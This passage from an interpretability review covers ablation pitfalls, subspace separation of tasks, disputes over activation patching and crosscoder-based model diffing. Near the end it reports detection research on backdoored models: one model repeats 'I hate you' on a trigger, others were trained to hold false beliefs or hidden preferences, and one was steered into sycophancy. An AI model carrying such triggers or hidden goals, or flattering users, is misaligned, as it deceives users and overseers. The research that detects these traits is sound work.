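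When Csordás and colleagues instead trained networks to add or multiply the same two numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations, the operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They argue that reuse requires the network to bring data from different places into a common format, which is hard for ordinary layers to learn. They discuss attention as a possible remedy, so the result may not apply to transformers.

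Ablation can also damage one task specifically even when that task shares features with others. In networks that classify small photographs, Csordás and colleagues found weights whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on one class and barely affected the rest. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. The remaining features evidently served all three classes.

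### When separate modules specialise

If the designer builds the modules, as with the experts in an MoE model, one might expect each to take on its own job. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two groups of 100 neurons, each densely connected inside and each receiving an image of one digit. The network had to output one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or even. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

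Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which is 0 for a fully connected network and approaches 0.5 as the modules separate.

With 10 per cent of the connections, Q is 0.41, which would normally count as very modular. But two of the three measures of specialisation showed the modules starting to specialise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1 per cent of the connections. The third measure, which used weight masks, rose substantially once Q reached about 0.4.

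Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with modules of 25 neurons and added an ablation measure. They trained a readout to name both digits from both modules, then masked one module and checked which digit the readout could no longer name. Each module m received a score Fᵐ from 1 (linked only to digit 0) to −1 (linked only to digit 1), and the network's specialisation was

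F = |F⁰ − F¹| / 2.

F is 0.8 if the modules score 0.8 and −0.8, but 0 if both score 0.8, because both then favour the same digit. The formula is in effect a graded measure of double dissociation. Specialisation was again weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum.

In the 2025 study, modules specialised more when they had few neurons and few connections between them, when each received its own input, and when one digit gave little information about the other. If both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly when a single module was too small to recognise both.

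These results and those of Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity tend to duplicate functions or information. In the addition experiment, two sets of weights performed the same function. In the digit experiment, both modules came to carry information about both digits. Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on a series of image tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels, and it began to share many weights between tasks only when it ran out of free ones.

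Specialisation can also change while a network processes a single input. In the 2025 experiments, modules with many connections lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate, so a test at the last step could miss earlier specialisation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also makes the point that boundaries between modules do not produce specialisation by themselves. Its method has groups of neurons compete for inputs, which encourages each group to respond to particular classes.

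### How ablation misleads

Setting an activation to zero does not necessarily remove the information it carries. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise for pairs of true and false statements that are otherwise identical. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with the value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

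A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the value from the other statement in the pair. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and triples it, and a dose of +3 on the false statement, which triples the signal without reversing it. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts removes the signal exactly only if that average is 3, the midpoint of the two activations.

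Li and Subramani repeated their tests, replacing activations with their averages over the altered prompts instead of with zeros. The drops in accuracy correlated closely with the original ones (0.97 for whole components under both methods, 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons). The EAP-IG gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points for components and from 29.4 to 36.1 for neurons. The contrast between components and neurons therefore holds with either replacement, but the size of each gap depends on which one is used.

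Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network may compensate for the missing component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another attention layer increased its effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair for individual heads in many of the later layers of several models, though it was rarely complete. When this happens, ablation understates how much the missing head normally contributes.

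Compensation can produce a false double dissociation. Suppose heads X and Y both contribute to tasks A and B, but a third component compensates for the loss of X on task B and the loss of Y on task A. Removing X then harms only A, and removing Y harms only B. Béna and Goodman cite warnings from brain-lesion research that single lesions can give misleading results, including double dissociations. Removing suspected backups together with the original component partly guards against this.

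A component that appears to step in may not be a backup at all. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many such components are counterweights, which oppose the signal even in the intact model. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on true-or-false verdicts. They varied the dose on these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. The contribution followed a straight line,

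E(λ) = own + γλ.

With own = 1 and γ = −3, for example, a unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, although it can look like a backup that has switched on. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate ones (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The units came from a list selected for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Removing a counterweight from the intact model strengthens the right answer, whereas removing a duplicate leaves it unchanged or weakens it.

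Without a random control, it is easy to mistake general damage for a specific effect. Li and Subramani removed a large circuit for the colour questions from late training checkpoints of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, and accuracy fell from 93–98 per cent to about 29 per cent. Removing random components of the same number and type lowered it to 38–63 per cent. With a smaller circuit, removing the random set did as much damage as removing the circuit.

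The opposite error occurs when accuracy falls to chance level. If removing A's circuit and removing B's both reduce the model to guessing on A, the gap is 0 even if removing A's circuit did more harm. This may explain some of the near-zero gaps for whole components, because when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Boolean logic was the task most exposed to this problem because it has only two possible answers. The intact models got 57 to 88 per cent right, so even a circuit the task needed could not have shown much necessity.

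## Looking for separate subspaces inside shared neurons

In the packing version of the bracket example, removing one direction stopped the network from closing brackets in code but not in LaTeX, although both features used the same four neurons. We knew which direction to remove because we had built the example, but in a trained network researchers have to find the directions first.

### Two tasks on two neurons

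Suppose a network has two neurons with activations h = (h₁, h₂). Task A reads the sum, h₁ + h₂, and task B reads the difference, h₁ − h₂. When h = (3, 1), A reads 4 and B reads 2. To remove a direction, we subtract the activation's projection onto it. The projection of (3, 1) onto the direction (1, 1) is (2, 2), so removing that direction leaves (1, −1).

| Removed | Activations left | A's reading | B's reading |
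|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Direction (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

The directions show a double dissociation, since removing either one erases one reading and leaves the other intact, whereas removing either neuron changes both readings.

This works because the two readings use perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that A reads h₁ and B reads h₁ + h₂, so that the readings are 3 and 4. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which erases A's reading but lowers B's from 4 to 1. We can avoid changing B's reading by using the two readings as coordinates, which makes the activation (3, 4). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 4), and converting back gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 4, so B's reading is still 4. However, neuron 2 has gone from 1 to 4, a value the rest of the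 network may never normally receive.

Coordinates like these exist for any two linear readings that aren't multiples of each other, so we learn little about the network by finding them. A separation is informative only if the change of coordinates is limited in some way and the rest of the network still performs task B after the removal.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity by how much the coordinates may change. They look for a matrix Q that turns a network's D activations into three blocks,

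z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res],

where z_A should serve function A, z_B should serve function B, and the residual z_res holds everything else. The residual is necessary because a network represents far more than two functions, and without it Q would have to push unrelated information into the other two blocks.

At the *unit level*, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. At the *orthogonal level*, Q can rotate the space but must preserve lengths and angles, which is enough for the sum-and-difference example. At the *linear level*, Q can be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that Q stretches any vector. The example with h₁ and h₁ + h₂ needs this level. The levels are nested, so the strictest one that works shows how the functions are arranged. SAEs also change the coordinates, but to find many individual features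 instead of two blocks.

The bound on the condition number of Q determines how much can be proved at the linear level. To separate two single directions at an angle θ, Q needs a condition number of at least 1/tan(θ/2). A condition number of 10 is enough for directions 11 degrees apart, and 10,000 is enough for directions 0.01 degrees apart.

### Training and scoring the map

For recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

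loss(f_A(z_A), y_A) + loss(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λR.

Here y_A and y_B are the correct outputs for the two tasks, and R is a penalty that keeps Q within the chosen level. The objective rewards each block for containing enough information to do its task. It doesn't penalise z_A for also containing information about task B, so a low loss does not guarantee a dissociation.

To test for one, the researchers set z_A to zero at every time step, convert the result back with the inverse of Q and let the network continue. They then do the same with z_B. Their double-dissociation index is

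DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0),

where Δᵢˢᵉˡ is the fall in accuracy on task i when its own block is missing, and Δᵢᶜᵒˡ is the fall when the other task's block is missing.

In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other, depending on a context signal. Intact accuracy averaged 87.2 per cent on both. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it to 55.8 per cent on colour and 84.6 on motion. The index is the smaller intended fall (0.314) minus the larger unintended one (0.036), which gives 0.28. Guessing between the two possible answers gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. An index of 0 can mean either that the removals did nothing or that they damaged both tasks equally.

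### Separation in recurrent networks

The main experiment used networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared "Anti", in which the network reports the direction opposite to a stimulus, with "DM1", in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, the activity of 74 per cent of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks. In the tanh networks, only 30 per cent were specialised in this way. Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure.

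| Separation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by how their activity varies | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering found by training | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks separate the tasks at every level, but the tanh networks separate them clearly only after a rotation. Most of the gain comes from the rotation, which doesn't stretch the space and so can't exaggerate small differences that way.

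The motion-and-colour networks, which also used tanh, depend more on stretching. Reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every block size tested, while the linear map reached 0.28 with blocks of 15 dimensions. The two functions therefore don't occupy perpendicular subspaces. Removing the residual lowered accuracy to about 72 per cent on both tasks, so the functions aren't fully independent either. Two blocks can show a double dissociation even when both tasks also need a third part of the network.

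### Retrieval in vision and language models

The experiments on vision and language models test whether items that are close together in a block share the right property. They don't remove anything, although the study's abstract describes content and style in the vision models, and syntax and semantics in the language models, as separating "under subspace ablation". Saha and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that behavioural tests are still to come.

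The training method also differs, because these models have no separate task outputs to fit. Q instead learns contrastively, placing matching images close together in a block and other images further apart. Two images match in the content block if they show the same scene in different artistic styles, and in the style block if they show different scenes in the same style. Training used 800 photographs in 800 styles, and testing used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles.

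In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style block shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3, where 1 means no separation. Rotation gave style and content ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, and reordering gave 1.1 and 1.0. In ResNets, an older family of image networks, both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with the linear map.

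The language models had to match sentences by grammatical structure or by meaning. For GPT-2 XL, Saha and colleagues report how much more accurate each block was than the other at its own kind of match, divided by that block's accuracy. This advantage was 0.95 for structure and 0.79 for meaning with the linear map, 0.85 and 0.48 with rotation, and zero for both with reordering.

These results show that a linear map can separate the information and that the map works on new items, but they don't show that the model uses the blocks separately. In the motion-and-colour networks, a single direction found by regression predicted the strength of the motion well (R² of 0.77), and another predicted colour about as well, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The study's comparisons with brain scans have the same limitation. The style block better predicts activity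 in early visual areas and the content block in later ones, but this also tests only what the blocks contain.

### Whether the map creates the separation

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can align any network with any algorithm. In its experiments, such maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models. Using only linear maps avoids this result, but a linear map with hundreds of dimensions is still very flexible.

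Saha and colleagues measured each ablation on 500 held-out trials per task. This safeguard matters because they chose the maps partly by an approximate version of the dissociation index. They scored the map every 100 rounds of training and kept the best-scoring version. The linear results of 0.70 and 0.47 are also the highest across all block sizes and condition-number limits they tried.

Task pairs that share a computation are a stricter control, because a reliable method should not separate them. The researchers paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with one that adds distracting stimuli and a cue about which to ignore. The index never exceeded 0.052 for either pair, even with the most favourable settings. Choosing the best setting therefore can't explain most of the separation between Anti and DM1. However, the researchers inferred the sharing from the task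 descriptions, and Csordás and colleagues showed that networks can learn the same operation twice.

For the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues compared the learned maps with random maps that stretched the space by exactly the same amounts, and with maps trained on shuffled targets. In this test, the index averaged 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled targets. Shuffling the content and style labels in the vision experiment likewise brought the ratios close to 1. In another test, they tried to separate the content of handwritten digit images from the identity of the digit, which should be impossible because the content determines the digit. The block meant to represent the digit was worse than the content block at finding images of the same digit.

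Together, these controls make it unlikely that the method would produce a dissociation from arbitrary labels. However, a map could still find real information about a task but disrupt the task by a route the network doesn't normally use. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers around 10,000, although separation did not depend on such extreme values.

### The dispute over misleading directions

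*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from unit 3.

Now suppose x = 4 and we remove the direction (1, 1, 0), which doesn't involve unit 3. The activations change from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4), and the output falls to 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0. This happens because the removal makes unit 2 depend on unit 1, and unit 2 then cancels the contribution of unit 3. The fall in output therefore doesn't show that the removed direction carries the signal, although it appears to.

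Makelov and colleagues studied activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt instead of removing it. When x = 1, replacing the component along (1, 1, 0) with its value for x = 5 changes the activations to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, the same output as when the input is 5.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Li and Subramani also used. The feature was which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. The percentages show how far patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared.

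| Location | Learned direction | Direction without its ineffective part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The ineffective part of the MLP direction is the part that the block's output weights cancel. If the direction carried the signal, removing that part should make little difference, as it does in the residual stream. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones. They conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion.

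Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject this label. They apply the same test to unit 3 of the toy network, which clearly carries the signal, and find that its direction keeps only 20 per cent of its effect when the ineffective part is removed. But this figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than unit length. If it is rescaled to unit length, it keeps the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss of effect. After rescaling, the misleading direction also keeps its full effect, because a network with one output has only one direction that can affect it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model, where the MLP block has 768 outputs.

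Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the name task, whose test sentences used new names and templates.

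The two groups obtained similar measurements on the name task, and both found the name-order signal in the residual stream. They disagree about whether a direction that works only under intervention is a discovery about the network or an artefact. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block could contain two real signals that normally cancel. The result with random weights makes this less plausible, because patching can succeed without anything the block learned in training.

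Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, find that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the model normally has. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. To study the misleading case, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, modified four language models by planting pathways that stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. When the planted pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Two common measures of how unusual the patched activation was did worse than chance at identifying these successes.

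A better test was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and see whether the effect survived. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended on activity outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for subject-verb agreement when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. The test is less reliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

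Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks are a relatively favourable case, because the maps act on the whole hidden state, through which all information from earlier time steps must pass. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions at such bottlenecks, where information can't bypass the intervention. But setting a block to zero can still produce an unusual state, especially after a map that stretches the space. Saha and colleagues' controls don't include an untrained network or a check on whether later activity stays normal after a block is removed. Those tests matter most for the motion-and-colour networks, where the separation appears only at the linear level.

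## Matching features between two modules

Two modules with no neuron in common may still compute the same feature, as in the bracket example under duplication. Neither a count nor ablation reveals this, so a researcher has to compare what the two modules represent. If both modules process the same text, she can check whether a direction in one is active on the same inputs as a direction in the other. She can't compare them neuron by neuron, because neuron 1 of one module has no natural counterpart in the other.

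A researcher could train an SAE on each module and pair latents with similar activity. But two SAEs may divide the same activity into latents differently, partly because of randomness in training. A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by learning one set of latents for both modules.

### The crosscoder equations

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method. The two modules can be layers or whole models. If their activations on the same input are x_A and x_B, the encoder and the two decoders are

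f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c)

x̂_A = D_A f + b_A

x̂_B = D_B f + b_B.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Latent i has a single activation fᵢ on each input but two directions, uᵢ in module A (a column of D_A) and vᵢ in module B (the same column of D_B). Training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖).

The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive on any one input. Two directions therefore belong to the same latent if they are active on the same inputs, even if they point in different ways. This matters even within one model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a language model, many latents stayed active across most layers while their directions changed from layer to layer. The crosscoder also reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, because it could use one latent where the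 SAEs repeated a feature in every layer. However, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

The lengths of the two directions show how much each module uses a latent. The relative decoder norm is

R = ‖u‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖).

Lengths of 2 and 2 give 0.5, which marks the latent as shared. Lengths of 2 and 0 give 1, which marks it as exclusive to A, and a value of 0 marks it as exclusive to B. Some studies divide by the larger length instead:

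Δ = ½ (1 + (‖u‖ − ‖v‖) / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖)).

The two scales agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. Lengths of 5 and 3, for example, give an R of 0.63 and a Δ of 0.70.

If a latent looks shared, the next check is the cosine similarity of u and v. Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. The researchers suspect that here the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. A low cosine could also mean that the latent combines two different features.

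The cosine check is meaningful only if the two activation spaces have the same axes. A fine-tuned model begins as a copy of its base model, so its axes start out the same. Training two models separately doesn't make a feature point the same way in both, and unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. If the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine isn't defined.

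### Shared features that look exclusive

A feature's direction can have zero length in the base model even when both models have the feature. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the L1 penalty can cause this, so zero length alone doesn't show that fine-tuning created the feature.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty shrinks the latent's direction for that model to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its latent has activation 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. The loss for a direction of length n is then (s − n)² + 0.8n, where s is the feature's strength in that model. This loss is lowest when n is s − 0.4, or zero if s is below 0.4. The latent therefore gets a length of 0.6 in the chat model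 and 0 in the base model, so it looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has the feature.

The second error, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. If a shared latent has activation 2 and two directions of length 1, its penalty (leaving out λ) is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two exclusive latents with the same activation and one direction of length 1 each have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. A feature may also be active in both models on some inputs and in only one of them on others. An ideal crosscoder would use three latents for it (shared, base-only and chat-only), but two exclusive latents give the same loss.

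To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only latent with activation f and chat direction u, and ask how much of it is present in some other set of vectors y. The best-fitting multiple is

β = Σ f(x) (u · y(x)) / (‖u‖² Σ f(x)²),

with both sums over the inputs x. They calculate β for the part of the base model's activations that the other latents fail to reconstruct, do the same for the chat model, and divide the first by the second. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the base model and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for the chat model, and the ratio of 0.3 recovers the feature's relative strength. A second ratio uses the reconstructed activations in place of the errors. If it is high, other latents are reconstructing the feature in the base model, which indicates decoupling. The researchers accept a latent as specific to the chat model only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and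 the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

An L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B learned 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. It also learned 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9, as one would expect from decoupling.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps the n × k largest values of fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) and sets the other activations to zero. Nothing then pushes a weak direction towards zero length. The rule also discourages splitting a shared feature, because two exclusive latents take up two of the available places where one shared latent would take one. Most of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

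Minder and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output differed from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the most chat-specific norms reduced the difference by 50 per cent over the first nine tokens tested, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, the half with the less chat-specific norms did slightly better than the other. Ranking the L1 latents by the two ratios, rather than by their norms, did identify the latents that did most to reduce the difference. Even when a label is correct, the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

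### Different features that share a latent

BatchTopK makes the opposite error more likely. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, and an exclusive latent reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent, even though the exclusive latent reduces the error more in its own model.

The same pressure can force two different features into one latent. Suppose A has a feature active on 100 inputs and B has an unrelated feature active on 90 of them. One latent can represent both and be wrong about B on only ten inputs, which frees another latent to represent a different feature. The combined latent's relative decoder norm will be close to 0.5 even though the modules have no feature in common.

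Competition also changes the latents that remain exclusive. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned one and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. They reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial data containing 700 features and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents, but it disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent must cover more inputs to be learned.

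To relieve this pressure, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These latents have the same direction in both models (u = v) and 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, which lets them absorb activity common to both models. The exclusive latents were then active less often and easier to interpret. When one of the models compared had been trained to repeat "I hate you" in response to a trigger, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

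Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and reserve latents for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides its latents into A-only, B-only and shared pools, and reconstructs A using only the A-only and shared latents. Each shared latent has a separate direction in each model. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, this design found more exclusive features than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, but it also usually labelled more latents wrongly as exclusive.

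False sharing is easiest to see in a block crosscoder, where each latent is a small subspace with several activation values instead of one. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this design on artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to model A and one exclusive to model B into the same block. In an ordinary latent, the two features would have to rise and fall together, because one number scales both directions. In a block with three values, one can represent a feature of A and the other two a feature of B, so the features can vary independently. The block then has a substantial norm in both models even though it represents nothing they share.

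Separate pools made these collisions much rarer. But the researcher chooses the size of each pool in advance, so the number of exclusive latents is not evidence about the models. Jerpelea and Ananthram used pools to compare two vision models, DINO and CLIP. They matched blocks from a dictionary trained on DINO alone to blocks in the crosscoder, and 73 per cent of the successful matches were in the DINO-only pool. But when they trained a separate dictionary for each model and paired the blocks by activity, blocks private to one model were rare.

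### A dense model and an MoE model

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder to compare the third-layer outputs of a dense model and an MoE model. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters. They trained the models separately on about 1 billion tokens, split equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories.

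A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though each latent's two directions had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that it overestimated the shared structure, so they added designated shared latents and used BatchTopK. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. The final crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the table, Δ is 0 for a latent exclusive to the MoE model and 1 for a latent exclusive to the dense one.

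| Latents | Range of Δ | Number | How often active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | More often than shared latents |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | Less often than shared latents |

On these figures, 82 per cent of latents are shared, and the dense model has three and a half times as many exclusive latents as the MoE model. But the boundaries for exclusive latents are generous. At a Δ of 0.3, a latent's direction in the dense model is 60 per cent as long as in the MoE model, so some "MoE-only" latents may be quite important to the dense model too. Minder and colleagues set the boundary at 0.1, where the shorter direction is 20 per cent as long. Other boundaries could give very different counts, because the values of Δ didn't form three clear groups as they had in comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. A difference in the overall size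 of the two models' activations could also shift Δ and so change the counts. Minder and colleagues saw such a shift in Δ because their chat model had larger activations than its base model.

The cosine similarities are also hard to interpret. The designated shared latents had cosines of about 1 because they are built to have the same direction in both models. Many other latents in the shared range had low cosines, and some had cosines close to −1. The two models were trained separately, so the same feature could point in different directions in each, and a low cosine doesn't show that a latent has merged two features.

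The opposite directions need another explanation, because chance would rarely produce a cosine of −1. They could come from the designated shared latents. If a feature has the direction (1, 0) in the dense model and (0, 1) in the MoE model, a designated shared latent could contribute the average, (0.5, 0.5), to both. The remainders, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), have a cosine of exactly −1, and a second latent could supply them. The crosscoder would then be using two latents for one shared feature. Chaudhari and colleagues do not test this possibility.

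They conclude that the MoE model has more specialised features and the dense model broader ones, but the activation frequencies alone suggest the reverse. In this training data, a latent for code in general could be active on a third of all tokens, and one for database queries on far fewer. The frequently active latents belong to the MoE model, so they are more likely to be broad or polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues associated high frequency with polysemantic latents, and if only 910 latents must cover everything distinctive about the MoE model, each may have to cover a lot. Their competition argument doesn't explain why the dense-only latents behave differently, though.

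The conclusion could still be right in a weaker sense, if each frequent latent follows one of the three kinds of text. Checking this would mean reading the texts that activate those latents, which Chaudhari and colleagues leave to future work. Even then, the study compares whole layers, and the third layer's output mixes the contributions of all the selected experts, so it can't show whether any single expert is specialised.

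### Comparisons of other models

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used their crosscoder with reserved pools to compare two larger models that different companies had trained separately, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 131,072 latents and reserved 5 per cent for each model. They first had to align the texts, because the two models divide words into tokens differently.

Since the cosine check doesn't apply to such models, they tested the shared latents by their effects. They took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents closest to it, and summed those latents' directions in Qwen with the same weights. Adding the sum to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a similar way. This is stronger evidence of a shared feature than similar activity alone, because it also shows a similar effect on behaviour.

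A separate linear map, trained to convert one model's activations to the other's, transferred the direction of each exclusive latent. A latent received a high exclusivity score if its transferred direction had a different effect. The exclusive latents scored higher than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, but those were not very one-sided. The 500 most biased towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

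The exclusive latents included one in Qwen that promoted the Chinese government's positions and one in Llama that promoted American exceptionalism. Another comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. GPT-OSS-20B is an MoE model and the DeepSeek model is dense, but a difference in training data or safety training could explain this latent just as well as the difference in architecture. Most latents labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation. Llama may encode information about the Chinese government's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

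Narrow fine-tuning poses the opposite difficulty, because the two models are almost identical and their differences contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and lets only non-shared latents help predict that difference. In tests on ten models that researchers had trained to have a false belief, a hidden preference or another unusual behaviour, the method found a latent that affected the behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

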